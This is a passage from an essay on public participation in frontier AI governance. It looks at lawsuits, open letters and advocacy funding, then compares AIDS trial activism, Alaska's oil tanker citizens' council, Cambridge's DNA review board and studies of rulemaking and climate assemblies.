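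The four nonprofits therefore say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of advanced AI. If one of them reassigned a $40-an-hour employee for 250 hours, its other work lost $10,000 of staff time. That might be enough to get the case heard, although the plaintiffs' real concern is a catastrophe rather than staff costs. The companies will probably argue that campaigning about AI is these groups' ordinary work. Even if the case is heard, the plaintiffs would still have to persuade the judge that the law permits a freeze.

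Attorneys general largely avoid this problem. The California Attorney General can sue under the same Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, without having lost any money. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after that filing. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI had other reasons to pause after a summer of accidents, so the timing is only weak evidence that Florida's motion caused the pause. Still, the pause came closer to what the nonprofits want than anything a private lawsuit had achieved.

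### Employees, advocacy groups and calls for a moratorium

Open letters require no legal standing, but officials can ignore them. The largest of 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July and two nonprofits helped organise. They wanted federal help to "buy time" for dealing with new dangers, along with better security and closer oversight of the labs. The employees have more influence than most signatories because labs need their skills and they know how the work is done. But they depend on the labs for their income, and few can speak for a hospital or a bereaved family.

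Two months later, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, contained three main demands:

- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluation of models and their development should be mandatory.
- Federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further.

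None of these had become federal law by early December. No public evidence connects the letter to the White House accord, which was signed 13 days later. The letter's signatories had warned that voluntary promises were not enough.

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). No government with a leading lab has adopted one. September's letter asked only for the text of the testing framework, and it had not succeeded by early November either.

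Some groups have moved from asking politicians for support to threatening to campaign against them. In October, Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Democrats won control of Congress the following month, which could make the demands in the Senate letter more realistic. But the result does not prove that voters wanted those rules, because they had many other reasons for their choices.

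### How little the letters overlap

Pielemeier compared the employees' letter with the two evaluators' letters and the human rights letter that MAP-AI published. Together they have just over 1,800 signatures, about three-quarters of them from the employees. All four groups want independent oversight, and three want shared standards, even though their signatories barely overlap.

Part of the separation was unavoidable, because only employees of frontier companies could sign "Pacing the Frontier", and the evaluators had reasons to keep their distance from those companies. But the four groups also organised at about the same time without working together and chose different priorities, which is better evidence of poor coordination. Pielemeier has an interest in this conclusion, since his organisation helps run MAP-AI and promotes such cooperation. It still seems right, because an official who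 receives four letters with different demands can easily adopt the mildest and say she has listened.

The American advocacy groups work together more than the comparison suggests. The two nonprofits behind the employees' letter were Encode and Guidelight. Encode also signed the letter to the Senate, as did a representative of Guidelight. Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI signed it too, two months before they sued. These links make joint campaigns easier, but they also mean several letters may come from much the same group of organisers.

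### Whether these groups represent the people they speak for

The public did not elect the organisations that signed these letters, and many depend on a few donors. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which signed the Senate letter. One of the institute's co-founders helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations. The coalition's steering committee consists of the institute, three other organisations that fund or promote technology projects, and a Canadian research centre. A long list of members can therefore make it seem that more people independently set the agenda than actually do.

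Companies have also questioned their critics' funding, sometimes aggressively. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, to find out whether Musk was behind their campaigns. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk did not fund the group and that it had criticised his AI company as well. OpenAI had some grounds to ask, since Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, but the subpoenas also covered the group's work on California's AI legislation. Small nonprofits may hesitate to criticise a company that can impose such legal costs.

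The groups have several answers. Public Citizen says it accepts no money from corporations or governments. The signatories of the Senate letter included the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the progressive Demand Progress and a military veterans' organisation, so they did not share a single political interest. Campaigners can also point to polls showing wide support for safety standards, although those polls are weaker evidence on whether people would accept a freeze. The industry also has much more money. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

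How much these doubts matter depends on what a group asks for. If a charity points out that an accident-reporting rule leaves out the victims, officials can check that themselves, whoever paid for the research. Stopping all development would affect patients waiting for new medicines as well as people afraid of a catastrophe, so a charity that demands it needs better evidence that the public agrees.

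Bereaved parents have the strongest claim to be heard because they describe what happened to their own families, but the rules they help bring about also affect other people's children. Nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots every day, according to a survey Duffy cites. Some of the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI's open-ended chats may have found comfort in them, and hardly any had a say in the decision.

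## Formal seats for affected people in drug trials, oil shipping and genetics research

Outside AI, people with no scientific training have sometimes gained a formal role in technical decisions about safety. This gave them a more direct say than a lawsuit or an open letter would. AIDS activists joined the committees that planned American drug trials, Alaskans got a permanent council to monitor oil tankers, and a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, set terms for genetic experiments at Harvard and MIT.

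### AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

In early 1989, AZT was the only drug approved in the United States that attacked HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. It slowed the disease but did not cure it. Many patients wanted to try experimental drugs, and often could get them only by joining a clinical trial. Researchers preferred participants who resembled one another, so that differences between them would not obscure a drug's effect. They turned away people who had abnormal blood tests or had already taken certain medicines. Terry Sutton, who was going blind from an infection, could not join a trial because he had tried another drug for it. "You only get to be a pure subject once," he said of such rules (Epstein 1996, *Impure Science*).

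In 1988, the protest group ACT UP brought more than 1,000 people to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. In 1990, a similar crowd went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The protests got officials' attention, but activists needed technical knowledge to argue about how to run a trial.

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how AIDS activists acquired scientific expertise. Mark Harrington, who wrote film scripts, stayed up one night listing words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members of his group. Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers on one treatment and at first understood none of it. After reading it about ten times, she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own jargon, like surfing.

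Researchers had practical reasons to listen to activists. One New York site screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of the drug ddI and found only three eligible. Some patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other drugs during them, which spoiled the data that the strict rules were meant to protect. Activists could tell researchers which trials patients would join and which rules they would obey.

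Some government statisticians had been criticising the same rules for years. David Byar argued that letting patients take other medicines during a trial would not undermine its statistics if researchers had assigned them to groups at random. For example, if 80 of 200 participants take an antibiotic, random assignment will put about 40 of them in each group, so the antibiotic is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups. The activists therefore strengthened one side of an existing scientific dispute, which was easier than overturning a consensus.

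AIDS activists most wanted seats in the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a network funded by the NIH whose committees decided which treatments to test. After activists walked uninvited into a meeting in late 1989, officials offered them a separate advisory group, which they rejected as insufficient. After a year-long campaign, Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research programme, opened all the meetings and gave each of 22 community representatives a regular place on a committee. Activists later became full voting members of these committees.

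Membership let activists see research proposals while scientists could still change them. Activists had much less access to drug companies' plans. Hoffmann-La Roche had its own community advisory board, but the company delayed trials of a promising drug for reasons activists could only guess at, and the board's members resigned together in early 1993. The drug did not work at the doses tested, so the delay may have done patients little harm.

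Funding left the activists open to criticism. Project Inform, a San Francisco group that explained treatments to patients, accepted $150,000 from the maker of AZT in 1992 to upgrade its computers. Opponents of the drug accused the group of betraying its community.

Entry rules became broader, and more trials allowed participants to take other medicines. Between 1988 and 1994, the share of new participants in the network's trials who were white fell from 82% to 56%. The ratio of men to women fell from about 13:1 to about 5:1. Epstein does not give activists all the credit, but according to one committee's minutes, a senior official told researchers they were under "a great deal of political pressure" to recruit more widely.

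Activists also designed parallel track, a scheme that Fauci adopted in 1989. It let people who could not join a trial get a promising drug while the trial was still running. Critics feared that nobody would volunteer for trials as a result. Fauci later said this had not happened. He was defending his own decision, but the main ddI trials did find enough participants to finish.

### Approving drugs on weaker evidence

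Many activists also wanted the FDA to approve drugs before trials had shown that the drugs helped patients live longer. They proposed relying on a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for sickness or death. The obvious candidate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys.

The FDA's advisers recommended ddI on this basis in July 1991, by five votes to two. The following April they looked at the first completed trial and concluded that the rise in CD4 cells had correctly predicted a benefit to patients. At the same meeting they voted eight to three to recommend another drug, ddC, in combination with AZT.

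Later evidence for ddC was worse. A larger trial, reported in 1993, found that 42% of patients on AZT, 43% of those on ddC and 39% of those on both became seriously ill or died. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Concorde, a European trial reported the same year, compared starting AZT early with waiting for symptoms. Early treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of the early group were alive, compared with 93% of those who waited.

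These results changed some activists' minds. The Treatment Action Group, which Harrington and others had formed after leaving ACT UP, warned in 1994 that quick approval might reward companies for producing more drugs like AZT. It complained that some companies were neglecting the follow-up studies they had promised. It wanted trials with as many as 5,000 participants, and early access for other patients in the meantime. Project Inform, which heard every day from people asking for new drugs, organised support for keeping quick approval.

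Drugs could sometimes be approved quickly on good evidence. In 1996 the FDA approved ritonavir, one of a new class of drugs, within days of its advisers' recommendation. A study of 1,090 patients had found a death rate of 4.8% among those who took it and 8.4% among those who received a placebo.

The disagreement shows why patients' consent shouldn't be treated as proof that a decision is right. A dying person has good reason to try an unproven drug, but later patients need to know whether it works. If companies can sell the drug without finishing the research, those patients may never find out.

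Participation also divided the movement. Epstein describes a growing gap between "lay expert" activists, who could talk to scientists as near equals, and "lay lay" activists, who could not. The lay experts were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. Some women in ACT UP's New York chapter, who had struggled to get meetings with the same officials, proposed halting such meetings for six months. Harrington and his colleagues left soon afterwards.

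The activists were also sometimes wrong. Members of the New York women's caucus denounced a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women as unethical, partly because it seemed to put fetuses before the women. Several African-American women who were helping to run the study defended it. The trial went ahead, and AZT cut the share of babies infected with HIV from more than a quarter to 8%. If every group had held a veto, the trial might never have started.

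### A citizens' council for Alaska's oil tankers

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, on Alaska's southern coast. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that owns the pipeline and the terminal at Valdez, soon agreed to help set up a group of local citizens to advise it. In a letter to a state senator, the group described its formation as a cooperative effort (Regional Citizens Advisory Committee, 1990). It later became the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council.

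Several people who helped to found the group also campaigned for similar provisions in federal law, and Congress included them in the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990. The relevant section of the U.S. Code notes a widespread belief that complacency in industry and government had contributed to the spill, and offers local involvement as one remedy. It takes its model from Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in Shetland that already had a partnership with local people. The act provides for citizens' councils with the following powers and limits:

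- Federal agencies must consult a council before taking substantive action on a permit or a site-specific rule for the terminal.
- A council chooses its own chair and staff.
- It can do its own scientific research, and reviews research that the law requires from the operators.
- Its role is "advisory only", and it cannot sue over matters arising under this section except to enforce a contract.

A council of this kind therefore has no veto and cannot take a company to court, a right that is central to tripartism. In Prince William Sound, the existing group took on the role under a clause that allows an alternative body if the government regularly certifies it as representative. Its contract with Alyeska gives it powers and duties similar to those of a council.

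The members of the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council include local fishing, fish-farming, environmental, recreation and tourism groups, Alaska Native organisations, and the towns and boroughs affected by the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Each member organisation appoints its own representative, according to the council's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025). Fishermen can therefore replace a delegate who serves them badly without asking the oil companies or the governor. Ten government agencies and a research institute have seats but no vote. Five volunteer committees handle technical work.

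Alyeska pays for the council. The budget began at $2 million a year, and the two sides renegotiate it every three years. By the council's own account, the contract gives Alyeska essentially no control over the council's activities as long as the council keeps to the agreed range of work. The contract also guarantees funding for as long as oil flows through the pipeline, though Alyeska could still press for a smaller budget after a critical report.

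This money lets the council hire staff and commission research. Its 2026 budget includes $105,000 to review spill prevention and cleanup plans, according to its *Long Range Planning* paper. Its managers also meet with Alyeska's managers every month, and its staff can request information about the terminal's operation and maintenance. Few outsiders seeking a say over frontier AI have comparable resources.

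### Joint research on tankers, and a long dispute over storage tanks

In the early 1990s the council and the oil companies disagreed about whether the tugs escorting tankers could save a disabled ship in a severe storm. In a 1999 article, George Busenberg, a political scientist whose work on the council includes *Citizen Participation and Collaborative Environmental Management in the Marine Oil Trade* (2007), distinguished two ways of handling such disputes. In adversarial analysis, each side hires its own experts and distrusts the other's, while in collaborative analysis the opponents jointly choose and direct one research team.

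The council and the companies tried the second way in 1995, when they formed a committee with the state regulator and the Coast Guard to supervise a study of the risk of tanker accidents. The researchers combined traffic and weather records with expert judgement in a computer model. Representatives of every side could question the assumptions as the work progressed, so no side could easily dismiss the results.

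The team estimated that safety measures adopted since 1989 had already cut the risk of a spill by about 75%. It recommended further steps, including a more powerful tug at Hinchinbrook Entrance, where tankers meet the open sea, and the companies stationed one there. This is good evidence that the council influenced a costly decision, although the companies also had a strong interest in avoiding another disaster.

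The council still spends some of its time on weather. In 2025 it helped draft a state resolution urging quick repairs to weather buoys, whose readings the Coast Guard uses in navigation decisions about loaded tankers leaving the sound.

A dispute over storage tanks shows how slowly advice can take effect when nobody has to follow it. Liners buried around the terminal's 14 crude oil tanks are meant to stop a leak from reaching groundwater, but investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in them. In 2019 the council urged the state regulator to make sure the liners would work. It then paid for research into ways to test them without damaging them, and found that Alyeska would need to test at least 20% of the liners to be confident in the result.

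The regulator has given Alyeska until November 2028 to complete the inspections, nine years after the council's recommendation. In August 2025 the company announced it would use a different test from the one the council had studied. Without the council, this problem might have received less attention, but only the regulator can force Alyeska to act. This account comes from the council, which was applying to have its status renewed.

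### Asilomar and the Cambridge residents' board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Some worried that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and cause disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume them.

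Scientists set the agenda, and the National Academy of Sciences lists the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg as head of the organising committee. Sixteen journalists and four lawyers attended, but laboratory technicians and people living near the laboratories had no delegation. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Participants agreed to match the strictness of a laboratory's precautions to the danger of each experiment, and to postpone some experiments. The NIH built on this approach in guidelines it issued in June 1976.

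Asilomar is a good example of experts restraining themselves before an accident. AI researchers copied it in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same place and drew up a set of AI principles. But the 1975 meeting did not settle whether the laboratories' neighbours would accept the risks, and a dispute over them began in Cambridge the following year.

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at P3, the second-highest of four safety levels. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. After the second hearing, the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The city then appointed nine residents to an Experimentation Review Board. None did scientific research, although several worked in public health. The chair ran a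 heating-oil business, and other members included a nurse and a structural engineer.

The residents, who were volunteers, spent roughly 100 hours on the subject. They questioned scientists from both sides, visited laboratories and held a mock trial in which opponents could challenge each other's claims. The moratorium continued while they worked. They did not need years of study, as the AIDS activists had, because they had only one question to answer and could hear experts argue over it.

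In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The Harvard Crimson reported praise from two professors, George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it. Wald said the board had "exercised sober judgement". His praise is unusually good evidence that the process was fair, because the board had decided against his side.

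The city council made the recommendations law in February. The main conditions went further than the federal rules:

- Each institution's safety committee had to include a representative of the laboratory technicians, and workers had to receive safety training, the National Library of Medicine notes.
- The committees also needed a member from the community.
- Institutions had to check whether experimental organisms were surviving in laboratory workers.
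- A permanent city committee would oversee the research, and experiments at the highest level remained banned.

The residents accepted most of the scientists' technical approach. Their additions mainly protected people who had not been at Asilomar, such as the technicians who would have been the first to fall ill.

The process delayed some research by about seven months, though probably by less at Harvard, which still had to finish its laboratory. Many scientists soon concluded that the fears had been exaggerated, partly because the weakened bacteria used in most experiments could not survive in the human gut. With hindsight, the delay prevented little harm. But the scientists at Asilomar had shared those fears, so experts alone would not have avoided the mistake. The rules did not drive research away. Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry in the 1980s, although having Harvard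 and MIT there probably mattered more than the law.

### What the groups had in common

| | AIDS activists | Alaskan council | Cambridge board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Their own organisations, some with grants from drug companies | Industry funding guaranteed by contract | Members volunteered |
| Access to information | Research proposals and committee meetings | Spill plans, and regular meetings with the operator | Witnesses from both sides and visits to laboratories |
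| Technical help | Taught themselves, with help from government statisticians | Paid staff, contractors and expert volunteers | Scientists who testified |
| How long the role lasted | Regular seats on continuing committees | As long as the pipeline carries oil | About five months, then a permanent city committee |

All of these groups had access to detailed information and someone to help them understand it. Only the Alaskan council had guaranteed funding, which probably helps explain why it has lasted more than 35 years, while the AIDS activists lost members to exhaustion, illness and death. A permanent place also matters more when the work takes years. Nine volunteers could decide on one set of rules in five months, but they could not have followed a dispute about tank liners for nine years.

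Each group also had some leverage over the institution it wanted to influence. Researchers could not run trials without patients. Alyeska had to repair its reputation after the spill, while Congress was considering a law. Cambridge could regulate laboratories within its borders. Knowledge made the laypeople more persuasive, but they might never have gained seats without this leverage.

Frontier AI differs from these cases in secrecy, speed and location. The Alaskan council's spill plans can be public, unlike the details of a model's most dangerous abilities. A board that takes five months, as the Cambridge one did, would be better suited to working on standing rules than to reviewing a finished model in 30 days.

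Location is a harder problem, because a model's harms are not confined to one place as an oil spill's mostly are. A city could refuse permission for a data centre, but a lab that disliked the city's rules could train its models elsewhere, and the city would have little control over them.

The AIDS activists were united by a disease rather than a place, and hospitals that depend on the same vulnerable equipment have a similar shared interest. Labs could fund a hospital council on terms like those in Alaska, with a contract that lasts as long as they sell models capable of finding software flaws. The hospitals would choose the members, and a few technical staff with security clearance could check the labs' tests. The labs would be hard to persuade, because they can release a model without any hospital's cooperation, whereas AIDS researchers could not test a drug without patients.

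## What comparative studies of participation have found

The AIDS activists, the Alaskan council and the Cambridge board are well known partly because they achieved something. Researchers have also compared participation across dozens or hundreds of decisions, mostly in environmental policy and American regulation. Their studies are a better guide to what usually happens than these three cases, though none covers frontier AI.

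Participation can have three different effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Suppose a hospital association helps to write a rule on releasing AI models that find software flaws:

- Changed text: the rule gives hospitals two months' warning instead of two weeks.
- Better result: criminals break into fewer hospitals.
- Greater acceptance: software companies that wanted an earlier release obey the rule without going to court.

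The longer warning might protect nobody if hospitals have no staff to make the repairs. Companies might also readily accept a rule that does no good.

### Comments on American regulations

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) tested whose comments on American agencies' draft rules made a difference. It covered more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, with almost 1,700 comments, and checked whether each final rule moved in the direction commenters wanted. Rules moved towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what other commenters wanted. Business influence also grew as businesses' share of the comments increased. Businesses sent about 57% of the comments, and public interest groups sent about 6%.

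The sample averages roughly 50 comments per rule, so most of these rules were probably obscure, and the results might differ for a well-known one. The method also can't distinguish persuasion from pressure. For example, a company that sends 40 pages of cost data may change an official's mind because the data are right.

Public comments also show only part of lobbying, because companies can talk to officials before a draft exists. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Regulated firms dominated the informal meetings and wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Groups representing the people who breathed the air sent a few general comments. The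 difference matters because officials have to answer serious objections but can pass over vague ones.

Later studies used larger samples and mostly agree. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office reviewed before publication. Rules changed more when more groups lobbied the office. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, stresses their finding that the process tends to favour business. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied financial rules written under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 crisis. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more likely to get the rules changed, apparently in part because they could pay for sophisticated legal and technical arguments.

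Groups with little money have tried sending very large numbers of comments. Judge-Lord found in *Policy Influence* that coalitions do better when they win support from more members of Congress. But legislators disproportionately side with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups run most of the mass campaigns. Broad alliances look more promising. Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* that agencies respond more to coalitions made up of different kinds of organisation.

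All of this research looks at changes to the text of rules. A rule that changes in the direction businesses wanted may have lost a pointless requirement or a necessary protection, and these studies don't distinguish between the two. Government consultations on AI so far are hard to judge for the same reason.

### Rules that interested parties draft together

In negotiated rulemaking, an American agency invites companies, campaign groups and other affected parties to join a committee that tries to reach consensus on a draft rule before the public sees it. A convener can advise on whether the subject is suitable and who should take part, and a facilitator can chair the meetings. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* explains that the agency must still publish the draft for comment, and that the agreement does not bind the agency or anyone else.

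Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, arguing that people rarely sue over a text they helped to write. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) checked both promises. Opponents had challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with about a quarter of all EPA rules, according to Government Executive's *Study: Consensus rulemaking not working* (1998). Negotiation also did not save significant time. Coglianese suggested that it can create new disputes, such as when a group objects to being left off the committee or accuses the agency of departing from the agreement.

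Twelve rules is a small sample. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of a lawsuit, six or more would end up in court about 5% of the time by luck alone. The EPA also chose which rules to negotiate. If it picked the most contentious ones, they might have attracted even more lawsuits without a committee.

Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the procedure, replied in 2000 that Coglianese had counted the wrong things. He argued that some delays had nothing to do with the negotiations, and that the lawsuits had not led courts to re-examine what a committee had agreed. Coglianese defended his work a year later in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*. There were so few rules that leaving out two of the six lawsuits would cut the litigation rate from 50% to 33%. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown that negotiation prevents lawsuits, and Coglianese's stronger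 claim, that it may encourage them, remains uncertain.

Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed about 150 people involved in eight negotiated rules and six ordinary ones. *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), their initial study, covered only negotiated rules, and they later added the ordinary ones for comparison. People involved in the negotiated rules were more satisfied with both the process and the final rule. In a later analysis of the same study, Freeman and Langbein concluded that negotiation was better at producing information, helping people learn and building trust.

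They also concluded that it made rules more legitimate, but they defined legitimacy as acceptability to the people involved in writing the rule. Someone who has bargained for months has a reason to think well of the outcome that someone who posted one letter lacks. The interviews are therefore good evidence that the people who helped write the rules accepted them, but very little evidence of what anyone else thought.

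Negotiation may also favour stronger participants, so a small charity could gain less than a company in the same negotiation. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found that negotiated rules seemed more responsive to participants than ordinary rules, but that their outcomes may be more unequal.

### Scoring 239 environmental decisions

The largest early comparison covers about 30 years of American environmental decisions, from waste sites to water plans. For *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford collected 239 published case studies and turned each into a set of scores. Coders read a study and judged how far the process had met five goals:

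- bringing the public's values into the decision
- improving the quality of the decision
- resolving conflict between interests
- building trust in institutions
- educating the public

They also recorded features of each process, such as who took part and how intensively they worked. Beierle and Cayford could then test which features went with high scores. They concluded that participation had generally improved environmental policy. Processes that brought a small group together for long negotiations tended to do better than public hearings. According to a 2008 review from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the level of government that organised the process mattered much less.

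The scores cover all three outcomes, which is rare, but coders had only what the original authors chose to write down, and many of those authors had organised or taken part in the process they described. The quality scores also mostly concern the decision itself, because few authors went back years later to measure effects such as changes in water quality.

Published cases may also be more successful than average. Suppose agencies run 1,000 processes and half succeed. Researchers write up one in five of the successes, because they make good lessons, but only one in 20 of the failures. The published record then contains 100 successes and 25 failures, a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Comparisons between formats are less distorted, as long as this selection affects hearings and negotiations about equally. But an agency that pays for months of negotiation was probably more willing to listen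 from the start, which could explain some of the better results.

Long negotiations also had drawbacks. Some groups reached agreement by leaving out awkward participants or postponing the hardest questions, and the wider public often knew nothing about their work. A process can therefore reduce conflict among its few participants without increasing trust among the much larger public.

In its 2008 review of this and other research, a National Research Council panel concluded that participation, when done well, improves both the quality and the legitimacy of decisions. That is encouraging, but the finding depends heavily on how "done well" is judged, and it is easy to call a process well run because it succeeded. The panel was less hopeful about ordinary comment periods, which "may or may not influence" decisions, according to the National Academies.

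Newer surveys of cases suggest that the best design depends on the problem. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) summarises two of these surveys. Intensive discussion made a significant difference for long-term environmental problems, but how well environmental interests were represented compared with economic ones mattered more for short-term problems.

### Paying someone to argue for consumers

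American electricity regulation offers better evidence, because many states made the same change at different times and the results are measured in dollars. A state commission decides how much profit an electricity company may earn. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created a publicly funded consumer advocate, typically an office of 10 to 15 people with a budget of $1 million to $2 million a year. The advocate sees everything the company files, presents its own evidence and can appeal to the courts, but has no vote. Like the Alaskan council, it has steady funding and good information.

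An Illinois case shows how a consumer advocate can work. In 2006, Commonwealth Edison asked the state commission to let it earn 11% a year on its shareholders' investment. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower return. The commission's own staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission settled on 10.045%. It did not adopt the group's figure but had to address the group's evidence, because a court could overturn a decision with no reasonable basis.

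Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, tested whether this happens generally. They collected all 1,349 major reviews of electricity prices from 1980 to 2007. Because a state that creates an advocate may already favour consumers, they allowed for each state's permanent characteristics. Their estimate therefore depends largely on how decisions changed within a state after it created an advocate, rather than on differences between states with and without one. They also allowed for interest rates, fuel prices, party politics and the size of the commission's staff.

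Companies also choose when to ask for higher prices, so the reviews that take place are not a random sample and are harder to compare. In any given year, a company was about 14 percentage points less likely to have a review if its state had an advocate, probably because it expected a worse result. Fremeth and colleagues corrected for this selection by estimating how likely each review was and using that estimate when they compared the results.

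After the correction, commissions in states with advocates allowed returns that were 0.45 percentage points lower. For a company with $1.75 billion of shareholders' money invested, the average in 2007, lowering the allowed return from 10.5% to 10.05% reduces what it can earn from $183.8 million a year to $175.9 million. The difference of about $7.9 million is 3.7% of the average company's operating income, or $6.12 a year on a typical household's bill. One such reduction would be worth several times the advocate's budget.

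Households in states with advocates also seemed to pay less relative to shops and factories, which saved a typical household about $42 a year. But the estimate relies on only three states that created advocates after 1990, and Fremeth and colleagues urge caution. If the estimate is right, most of the households' gain came from other customers, not from the company's profits.

Even the main estimate is less solid than its sample of 1,349 reviews makes it look. Sixteen states created their advocates after 1980, but seven of them did so in 1981, so those seven have only one year of earlier data. Politics may also have changed at about the same time. As a check, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states had advocates, and found a larger effect of 0.83 points. This method works only if ombudsmen are unrelated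 to electricity decisions except through advocates. That is doubtful, because states with ombudsmen may also be more likely to appoint commissioners who are tough on companies.

Still, this is probably the best statistical evidence that giving outsiders money and access, without a vote, can change decisions. Whether the decisions were better depends on who is asked. Lower bills helped households, but the study did not measure whether companies cut maintenance or customers trusted the commission more.

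### What happened to 149 French proposals

Citizens' assemblies on climate have become common enough to compare. France held the best-known one from October 2019 to June 2020. Its 150 randomly chosen members had to find socially fair ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. President Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to Parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. *Deliberating on Climate Action* reports that the members approved 149 measures and Macron committed himself to 146.

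People still disagree about how many of the French climate convention's proposals became policy. *What went wrong with the French climate convention* counted those included in the government's climate bill and its direct decisions. The consultancy Carbone 4 made its own count when it analysed the climate law. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) looked back at the convention's effect on policy several years later, in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*.

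| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in part or changed | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What went wrong with the French climate convention* | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Carbone 4 | 12% (18 proposals) | 70% (105) | 17% (26) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The biggest disagreement is over proposals that the government weakened. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. That may be classed as either a modified proposal or a rejected one. The date of the assessment also matters, since a measure missing from the 2021 law could appear in a later one.

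The French government judged its record on carrying out the Citizens' Convention for Climate's proposals more favourably than its critics did. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that officials considered partly or fully carried out. The campaign group said all 12 belonged in the 2021 budget bill and were missing from it. *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies?*, by the activists Bourdeaud and Ollivier, counts only measures in real effect and finds 15.

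None of these counts establishes what the convention caused, because France might have adopted some measures anyway. Pfeffer and colleagues examined nearly 500 recommendations from six assemblies and judged what would have happened without each assembly, using more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys. They found that about a third of the French recommendations made a difference, often after the government had weakened them. Averchenkova and colleagues found that 71% of the French recommendations became policy in some form. If both studies are right, perhaps half of the adopted measures owed little to the convention, though this comparison is rough because the two teams used different methods.

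The other five assemblies, in Austria, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and Berlin, had little or no effect. Officials ignored or rejected about six in ten of the recommendations that made no difference, and the rest added little to what governments were already doing. Pfeffer attributes the French assembly's greater influence mainly to Macron's promise, which gave the members legal help with drafting and put the government under public pressure. The other assemblies were not obviously worse designed, but their sponsors had less power or less interest in the results. The World Resources Institute's *Citizens' Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* found that assemblies had more influence locally than nationally.

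About 67% of the assemblies' recommendations were more ambitious than existing government policy, and only one was less ambitious. This is limited evidence that assemblies lead to better results, because organisers had asked members for ways to tackle climate change, so members were unlikely to propose doing less, and the researchers did not measure whether emissions fell. In November 2025, CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* still described the impacts of national assemblies as "not fully understood".

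### Whether people accept a decision they dislike

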